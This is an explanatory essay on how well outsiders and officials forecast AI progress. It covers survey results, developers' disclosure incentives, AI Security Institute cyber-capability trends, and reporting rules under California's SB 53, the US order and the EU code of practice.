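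Assuming that the bias doesn't depend on capability is generous to the developer. A company that wants every launch to look impressive will understate its strongest models most. In the extreme case, Tarn says "about 65" whether its checkpoint scores 70 or 90, so the statement gives forecasters no information about the score.

### A survey of forecasts for 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, gives a good idea of how well outsiders forecast in practice. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. They responded between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Epoch AI later helped compare the forecasts with the outcomes.

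| Question | Level shown at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 matches an expert's solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
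| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | +$14.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | Under 0.5% | 2% | About 0.6% | −1.4 points |

AI Digest found most of the respondents through X and its newsletter. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The respondents still underestimated several of the outcomes. Those who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected them later.

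Respondents' largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench, a hacking test. Epoch AI inferred from the few dozen respondents who gave their reasons that some forecast too low because they expected developers to hide their progress. The question was about the best reported score, and these respondents thought companies would be reluctant to report a high one because it would bring unwelcome scrutiny. Companies reported high scores anyway. Epoch AI also found that many of those who gave reasons had not extended the benchmark's past trend.

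Perhaps half of the largest miss came from an outdated baseline. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, and adding that gain to 45% would have given 72%, halving the error.

Even so, the respondents who expected concealment show how suspicion can make a forecast worse, because they corrected for a bias that wasn't there. A developer with a reputation for managing expectations can therefore leave the public worse informed even when it reports its results in full.

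The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for models acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. The median was only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but Epoch AI counts that rating as raised too. Respondents had doubted that models could give real help to people without expert training, and a few expected OpenAI to understate the danger. Yet soon after the survey, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats.

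OpenAI made these forecasts harder to score in April 2025, when it replaced the risk framework the questions relied on. It dropped persuasion from its categories, so nobody could settle the question about persuasion. Binksmith and colleagues thought at the time that the biological question would be unanswerable too.

Revenue was the one subject on which respondents had something close to earnings guidance. The organisers quoted OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion for 2025 and pointed out that its annualised revenue would have to be higher than that by December. They also gave the latest revenue reports they had, but OpenAI's was from August 2024. With better figures, the three companies' starting total would have been about $6.4 billion instead of $4.7 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the higher starting total.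 Out-of-date numbers might explain 40% of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8 times in a year instead of 3.4. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70% to 87% on the benchmarks.

### What the o3 demonstration did to the forecasts

OpenAI's o3 demonstration came about three weeks after the survey opened, so the organisers could compare forecasts from before and after. The demonstration raised the highest known score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%, which was already above the earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of the following year.

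Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the demonstration was about 30 points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right mainly because the two groups missed in opposite directions.

The score came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests decided the outcome and never put o3 above about 19%. But forecasters who had seen OpenAI's higher score were much closer to the truth than those who hadn't. As the formula implies, a biased statement can still be very informative if the bias is small compared with the forecaster's uncertainty.

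The preview may have hurt forecasts on SWE-bench Verified more than it helped them. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, and some respondents argued that a benchmark already at 72% would soon be close to its maximum. According to Binksmith and colleagues, that score allowed o3 five attempts at each problem, while the survey counted only first attempts. By May 2025, the best score that counted was only 70%. Starting from OpenAI's figure may be one reason the median forecast of 88% was too high, though some respondents started from the older figure of 55%.

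### Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

AI Digest's respondents were volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has put similar questions to specialists and to superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting world events. Its 2022 tournament included 169 people from the two groups. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that have since been settled.

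On four AI outcomes, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Three of the outcomes were scores on written tests, and the fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Some of the error on the written tests could have come from information that companies kept private, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, but nobody at any company could have known the Olympiad result three years in advance.

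The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median specialist predicted 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Forecasters can evidently be wrong by a factor of 30 or more even when AI developers have not shaped their expectations.

The Forecasting Research Institute's studies of biology include forecasts that were far off in both directions. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but o3 could do it by April 2025. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000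 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match such a team.

It is hard to blame this error on a developer's silence, because outsiders were able to make the missing measurement. The institute and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, found out what o3 could do by testing it themselves. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper on the study, they ran the comparison because the experts had said this ability would raise the risk so much.

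By contrast, forecasters overestimated how well beginners would do with AI's help in a real laboratory. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the results of a trial run by the non-profit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use mid-2025 AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

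No developer had hidden anything relevant to that trial, since nobody yet knew its result. The two studies suggest that people underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much the models would help beginners in the lab. Publishing every test score on time would not have corrected that overestimate, and might have made it worse.

### Whom to believe about mathematics

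Forecasters disagree about how much to trust developers, and their disagreement over mathematics had a clear outcome. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys several hundred experts. In August and September 2025, it asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median forecasts of 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030.

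Experts with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's January 2025 statement that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might need "a year or year and a half", and they treated it as strong evidence. Those with low forecasts generally didn't mention it or dismissed what companies say. One cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who had said in June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. The formula predicts that people with different views of σ_b will give the same statement different weights, in this case from a lot to none.

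Hassabis's window closed in July 2026. On September 8, OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, which came from a model that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* described as "not available to the public". Hassabis had predicted the result about two months too early and from the wrong company, but his statement was a far better guide than the experts' median. One success doesn't make company statements reliable, and events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Still, anyone who ignored the statement because of who made it missed useful information.

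Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in 2025, finds something similar over a wider range of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He estimates that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. The comparison is informal, and Todd had argued publicly that progress would be fast, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow.

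Developers' public forecasts were higher than everyone else's, which suggests that low forecasts from developers were not holding outsiders' expectations down. Outsiders whose forecasts were too low had mostly discounted the companies' claims as hype.

Some outsiders did expect too much. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as they had described, and later revised the figure to 75%.

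### Extending the trend

Forecasters who distrust developers can ignore their statements and extrapolate from published results. This would have worked well in the 2022 tournament, where individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal but still didn't beat the rule. The institute cautions that the rule did well partly because many of the questions, which also covered climate and weapons, concerned things that change slowly.

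If developers always publish a result three months after they get it, the public trend line runs three months behind the private one, and extending it still predicts the next published score. The prediction becomes wrong if the delay changes. If the delay grew from one month to seven, published scores would fall six months behind the line, which is 7 points on Epoch AI's index at a rate of 14 points a year. Forecasters can allow for a delay if they know how long it is, just as they can allow for a known bias.

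Choosing which trend to extend is a bigger problem. LEAP's panellists had to predict how long a software task the best AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting point of 1.5 hours on April 20 and a median expert forecast of 3.4 hours. Doubling every seven months, as in the older trend, would give 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours, so the experts were forecasting as if that trend would continue. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which meant that almost all of the progress the median expert expected by the end of December had already happened.

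Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks before that survey opened and had called it a leap. The panellists could have raised their forecasts in response, but apparently most didn't raise them much. Todd forecast 6 hours, which would require a doubling about every four months, and thought in October that this was on track.

Todd's earlier forecasts were too low because he wasn't sure the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread the charts. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb very quickly. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. The best model was at 40% by the end of 2025 and at 94% by September 2026.

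Programming forecasts went wrong in a similar way. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost immediately. A reader commented that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so luck could have changed the score a lot. But luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because the experts had expected 14% in 2026, or about two problems.

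AI Digest's follow-up survey, introduced in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, closed on January 25, 2026. It has no final results yet because it covers predictions for the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, has scored ten of her own 2026 predictions early. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she judged in August that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, while video and practical organising were roughly on schedule. She had given AI an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party this year but found no clear case of it.

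### How much of the error comes from developers

Developers' conduct probably explains a small part of the usual error in forecasts a year or more ahead. Buck estimated that working inside a leading company gives someone about 2.5 months of foresight. That covers about a fifth of a one-year forecast, and insiders would have to guess the rest too. Forecasts about carbon capture, the laboratory trial and public concern about technology all had large errors, even though no AI developer was hiding the answers.

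The o3 demonstration is the best evidence on the other side. News of a single unreleased model moved the median FrontierMath forecast by about 40 points. If OpenAI had said nothing until it released o3 in April, everyone surveyed would have answered without that news, and the median would probably have stayed about 30 points too low. Different people answered before and after the announcement, but that could hardly explain so large a change. Forecasters also couldn't have predicted the jump from a trend, because the public record on FrontierMath was a month old and stood at 2%. Developers' choices about what to disclose therefore matter most when a capability jumps, which is also when outsiders most need to know.

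Outsiders also depend heavily on developers to forecast how much AI is speeding up AI research, because most of the evidence is inside the companies. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, needs a figure for how much faster AI makes programmers. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated about four times in an internal survey in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median estimate in the update was two times. He had no long public record to extrapolate from and no way to check whether Anthropic's staff were overestimating.

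## What policymakers can see and when

Forecasters surprised by a new model can publish better numbers the same day, but a government may need a year to respond. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three experts for advice on AI policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) provided it in June 2025, and Newsom signed a transparency law that September. The EU's rules for the most advanced models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In Britain, a cybersecurity bill was still part of the government's legislative programme in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026).

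Technical defences can also be slow to put in place. Anthropic and OpenAI gave themselves until the first half of 2027 to replace their own vulnerable cryptography, even though they had known about the problem before almost anyone.

*Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates that the best undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the public frontier in early 2026. If that is right, officials who saw every internal model on its first day would gain about two months. That is enough time to warn hospitals and get some software repaired, but not to pass a law. To pass a law in time, officials need good forecasts of models that don't exist yet, and early access to finished models provides these only indirectly.

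### What the law gives each authority

| Authority | What officials get | When | Is it compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | A model to test | Before release, for as long as the company allows | No |
| US government, under the June 2026 order | Access to models with the strongest cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | No |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes |
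| EU AI Office | Notice of a very large model, then a report on it | Notice within two weeks of the trigger, and a report around the time of release | The notice is, but the code that sets out the report is voluntary |

**United Kingdom.** The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it has no regulation to enforce. Outside testers in general have been getting less time with models. Some told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they now had days with a model instead of weeks, and they often share one connection with a usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that because developers grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." A government institute has more influence than a small non-profit, but it can't insist on access either.

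**United States.** The White House text of the June order calls for "a classified benchmarking process", though news coverage has said only that the benchmarking "may be" classified. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing, but TechTarget questioned whether the scheme would be voluntary in practice for companies that want government contracts.

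According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days of access instead of 30, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The companies may have wanted officials to know less, but 90 days is also a long time to hold back a product while rivals release theirs.

On August 4, the leading developers agreed to a framework for carrying out the order. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials had told companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, not early checkpoints. A company's staff may have been using a model for months by the time officials receive it.

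The government can act much faster once it is alarmed. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign nationals, reportedly because users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic cut off all users, and the department had lifted or eased the controls by the end of the month. But the order covered only those two models, so, as the America First Policy Institute points out, Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept using a stronger successor. The institute cites reports that one finished training in late June.

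The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now law, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models. They can report quarterly or choose "another reasonable schedule" if they tell the state in writing, although researchers often describe the reports simply as quarterly. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, certain crimes or attacks without meaningful human oversight, or loss of control. The summary wouldn't have to include a sudden improvement in mathematics or office work.

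SB 53 also requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. But the law defines deployment as giving a model to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company never triggers the report. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* adds that the state receives summaries, not the underlying test data, and cannot independently verify the summaries.

**European Union.** The EU can get the earliest notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers reserve computing power well ahead, according to the Act's preamble on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital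 112* page, so they can often tell before training ends that a model will reach the threshold. But the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so officials learn that a large model is coming but little about what it will be able to do.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise more. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, asks them for a detailed report on each model by the time they put it on the market. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. Officials might therefore get the full report three weeks after the public gets the model.

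The code also asks for forecasts much like the earnings guidance that listed companies publish. For each risk with defined levels of capability, developers must estimate when they will have a model above the highest level they have already reached. They must also describe how they plan to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ from it. METR (2025) published a template for companies' safety frameworks that includes a section for the timing estimate. Developers give this information to officials, and the code requires them to publish only summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce risk.

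It is less clear how much the EU can see of models that companies use only internally. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a privacy professionals' association, says that the Act excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps* reads the exemption more narrowly and argues that the Act may cover a system once a company starts using it internally. Nobody has tested where the exemption ends. The EU also had trouble seeing Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was apparently not making available there in spring 2026, while OpenAI did approach the EU about early access to a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5. The Decoder's article *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* took this as a sign of how much the EU depends on American companies' goodwill.

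### How early access worked in Britain

AISI has had some of the best access of any government body, and AI progress in hacking still surprised it. The institute measures the length, in human working time, of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, as the institute reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

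The revision makes a large difference to anyone planning a year ahead. The tasks AI can complete become 2^(12/8) = 2.8 times as long in a year if the doubling time is eight months, and 2^(12/4.7) = 5.9 times as long if it is 4.7 months. An official who began drafting a law in November 2025 would have had to double their one-year forecast of task length only three months later.

Capabilities then grew much faster than even the faster trend predicted. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months on the first estimate and 23 on the second. Mythos Preview, announced about six months after Sonnet 4.5, succeeded on every attempt at all six of AISI's tasks that were at least eight hours long.

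That comparison exaggerates the jump if Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model of its time at these tasks, and six tasks is a very small sample. AISI also had few human timings for them and relied partly on experts' guesses. But it limited how much text each model could produce per task, which understates what the newer models can do. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single earlier model is left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reported that the safety research firm Lyptus Research got 5.7 months for the period since 2024. The exact rate is uncertain, but progress was clearly faster than AISI had thought in November.

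AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release, so it knew about the model before the public did. But those tests took place in the spring, too late to correct forecasts made the previous autumn. The version that partners received also completed the simulated attack on a company network twice as often as the version AISI tested first. A government that tests only one checkpoint can underestimate the model its hospitals and banks will face.

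Honest error explains this better than concealment, because Mythos Preview was also above Anthropic's own trend. In April, Anthropic also estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic's estimate made its lead look large, which may have helped it with customers, but Anthropic could not see OpenAI's internal work. An institute that tests both companies' models can better estimate how soon one will match the other than either company can.

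Access also has the advantage of giving ministers something specific to warn people about, and they cited AISI's Mythos evaluation in an open letter to business leaders. Defenders' time to prepare depends partly on how soon models that anyone can download gain similar abilities. AISI estimated that in mid-2026 the best of these models trailed the leading closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from an earlier gap of six to ten months. Newsom's law took twice as long as that lag to go from the request for advice to the signature.

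In 2023, three companies had just promised the UK government early access. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone doubted that this alone would give the government enough long-range foresight. They wanted developers to report before and during training as well, ideally starting at least a month before training began.

### What companies tell legislators and investors

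Some surprises could come from developers telling legislators one thing and investors another. Proving this would require two statements about the same capability, made at about the same time, that can't both be true. Two pairs of statements seem at first to meet this standard.

OpenAI set its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher on the day it announced a structure that made raising money easier. Nine days later, in a post that argued for minimal additional regulation, it forecast only "very small discoveries" in 2026. Both statements were public, and the post also predicted more significant discoveries from 2028, which fits the target. This weakens the possible criticism that OpenAI meant the target for investors and the forecast for regulators.

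Anthropic's statements about its own research come closer to conflicting, but they don't contradict each other. In its public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below the warning threshold of two, while in its November filing it told investors that it might soon reach that threshold. Progress over the three months could explain the difference, especially as the private estimate in August was already close to two. Still, investors seem to have got a clearer warning than readers of the risk report.

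A real contradiction would be hard to find, because private briefings usually leave no public transcript. Sworn testimony would be better evidence, since it has a date and a known audience, and lying carries a penalty.

SB 53 provides another partial check. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements to any audience about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If Tarn, the hypothetical developer, told legislators to expect 65 on a coding benchmark when its checkpoint already scored 80, it would break this rule only if the score bore on catastrophic risk.

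### Reporting on internal models

Several proposals would have developers report on internal models well before release. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Developers would also report how internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking, and what share of the computing power they use to run models internally goes to unreleased ones. A sudden rise in that share could be a sign that a company had a model much better than its public one.

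The America First Policy Institute offers the US government three choices. It could interpret the existing voluntary scheme to cover undisclosed models, require companies to hand over such models as soon as they beat the company's previous best, or ask for regular reports, perhaps monthly, on the models' capabilities. Regular reports would intrude least and would let officials build their own trend line of how fast a company is improving, which they can't do from a single model handed over shortly before launch.

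The main objection is that reports could reveal trade secrets. A rival would learn something valuable about a company's strategy from a report of a new training run or a large shift of computing power to internal work. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors first and publishing them after a short delay, or publishing only a summary. Their strongest reply is that developers already publish much of this information when it suits them, as Anthropic did with its scores for Mythos Preview.

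Disclosure could also intensify competition. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that rivals might speed up their own work if they saw a company moving its computing power to internal research, and they prefer confidential reports in such cases. This agrees with Ding's model, in which a private channel led advanced laboratories to report more of the dangers they found. But a confidential report avoids this problem only if it stays confidential, and officials at several agencies would have access. Mulani and Whittlestone recommend a small team with strict security.

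They also warn that a company may decide not to run a test if a bad result can bring penalties. They suggest limiting how officials can use the results, and possibly protecting companies from liability. SB 53 has this weakness to some extent, because the state receives summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk, which gives developers a reason to assess less often.

In the United States, companies might also argue that compulsory reports violate their right to free speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 1985, in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, that states may require advertisers to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. In 2024, a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. A law requiring dated benchmark scores would probably be easier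 to defend than one requiring forecasts, because a score looks more like the factual information in *Zauderer*, while an opinion about the chance of catastrophe is closer to the definitions in the X case.

### Scoring developers' forecasts

The EU code already calls for forecasts from developers, but none of its commitments requires anyone to check them against what happened. A regulator could do this with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

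Suppose Tarn privately believes there is a 70% chance that it will reach the next risk level within six months. If it files 70%, its expected score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

If it files 20% to avoid attention, its expected score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.46.

An honest forecast gives the best expected score, so a developer that cares about its record has a reason to be honest. That reason may be too weak, because a poor score hurts the developer less than a costly new regulation would.

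The code names four risks that every signatory must assess, including hacking and loss of control. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that about five to 15 developers would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. If each developer updated its estimates for all four risks once a year, the AI Office would get 20 to 60 forecasts a year. The office could then detect an industry-wide bias much sooner than outsiders could, although the forecasts would not be independent and some might take years to check against outcomes. It would still have few forecasts from any one developer.

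Developers could also weaken the system by changing the definition of a risk level before a forecast comes due, since they write the definitions themselves. The code lets them give wide ranges and take account of estimates made jointly with other companies, which could hide what one company knows. A regulator would need to fix the definitions when a forecast is filed and date a capability from the day it first appeared internally, since a developer can choose when to release a model.

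A regulator, unlike outsiders, could also check what the company knew when it filed. Under the code, developers are to keep detailed records of their model evaluations for at least ten years after a model reaches the market, and to give them to the AI Office on request. If Tarn filed 20% while its latest checkpoint was one point short of the next level, the regulator could see that in the records. Almost all public disputes about developers' forecasts lack this kind of dated evidence of what developers privately knew.

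Even if a developer filed excellent forecasts, officials would still be surprised without staff to read them and work out what they mean. The experts who led the drafting warned that in the AI Office it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier and think about what it meant for the Office's work. They asked for a foresight unit and supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Better-informed officials and a less informed public

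Most of these arrangements give information only to officials. SB 53 exempts the reports on internal use from California's public records law. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, the annual report that the state must produce from January 2027 covers anonymised information about safety incidents. The US benchmarks are classified, and Nolan reported that the administration did not plan to publish the August framework either. People outside a small group of companies and officials don't know exactly which models it covers or which partners get early access. A source told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

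Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a classified hacking test is harder for developers to train on and doesn't teach criminals which attacks work. But a framework's definitions and deadlines contain no attack methods. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, complained that rules meant to protect the public can't work if only the companies know them. Smaller companies, whose open models seem to fall outside the scheme, fear that customers will come to prefer models that appear to have the government's approval.

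Private channels could also make public information worse. A company that has told the government about a capability can say it has done its duty, and may feel less pressure to tell anyone else. Officials who depend on the company's goodwill to learn about its next model have a reason not to contradict its public statements. Forecasters would still have only the company's announcements and occasional leaks, but the officials who could correct a misleading impression would have promised confidentiality.

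Britain shows that confidential access can still lead to published findings. AISI gets its access by agreement, yet it published its estimates along with the method and the reasons to doubt them. It didn't publish its February revision until May, so for about three months anyone relying on its published figure of eight months was using one that AISI had already replaced. It may have wanted to check a provisional result, and three months is a short delay for a government body. At the new rate, though, models would have got about one and a half times better in that time.

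Legislators need public evidence more than security agencies do. An agency can repair government networks based on a classified test result, but a legislature has to debate a bill in the open and persuade voters that it is worth the cost. Members who have seen the classified result can't use it to answer a company that says the danger is years away.
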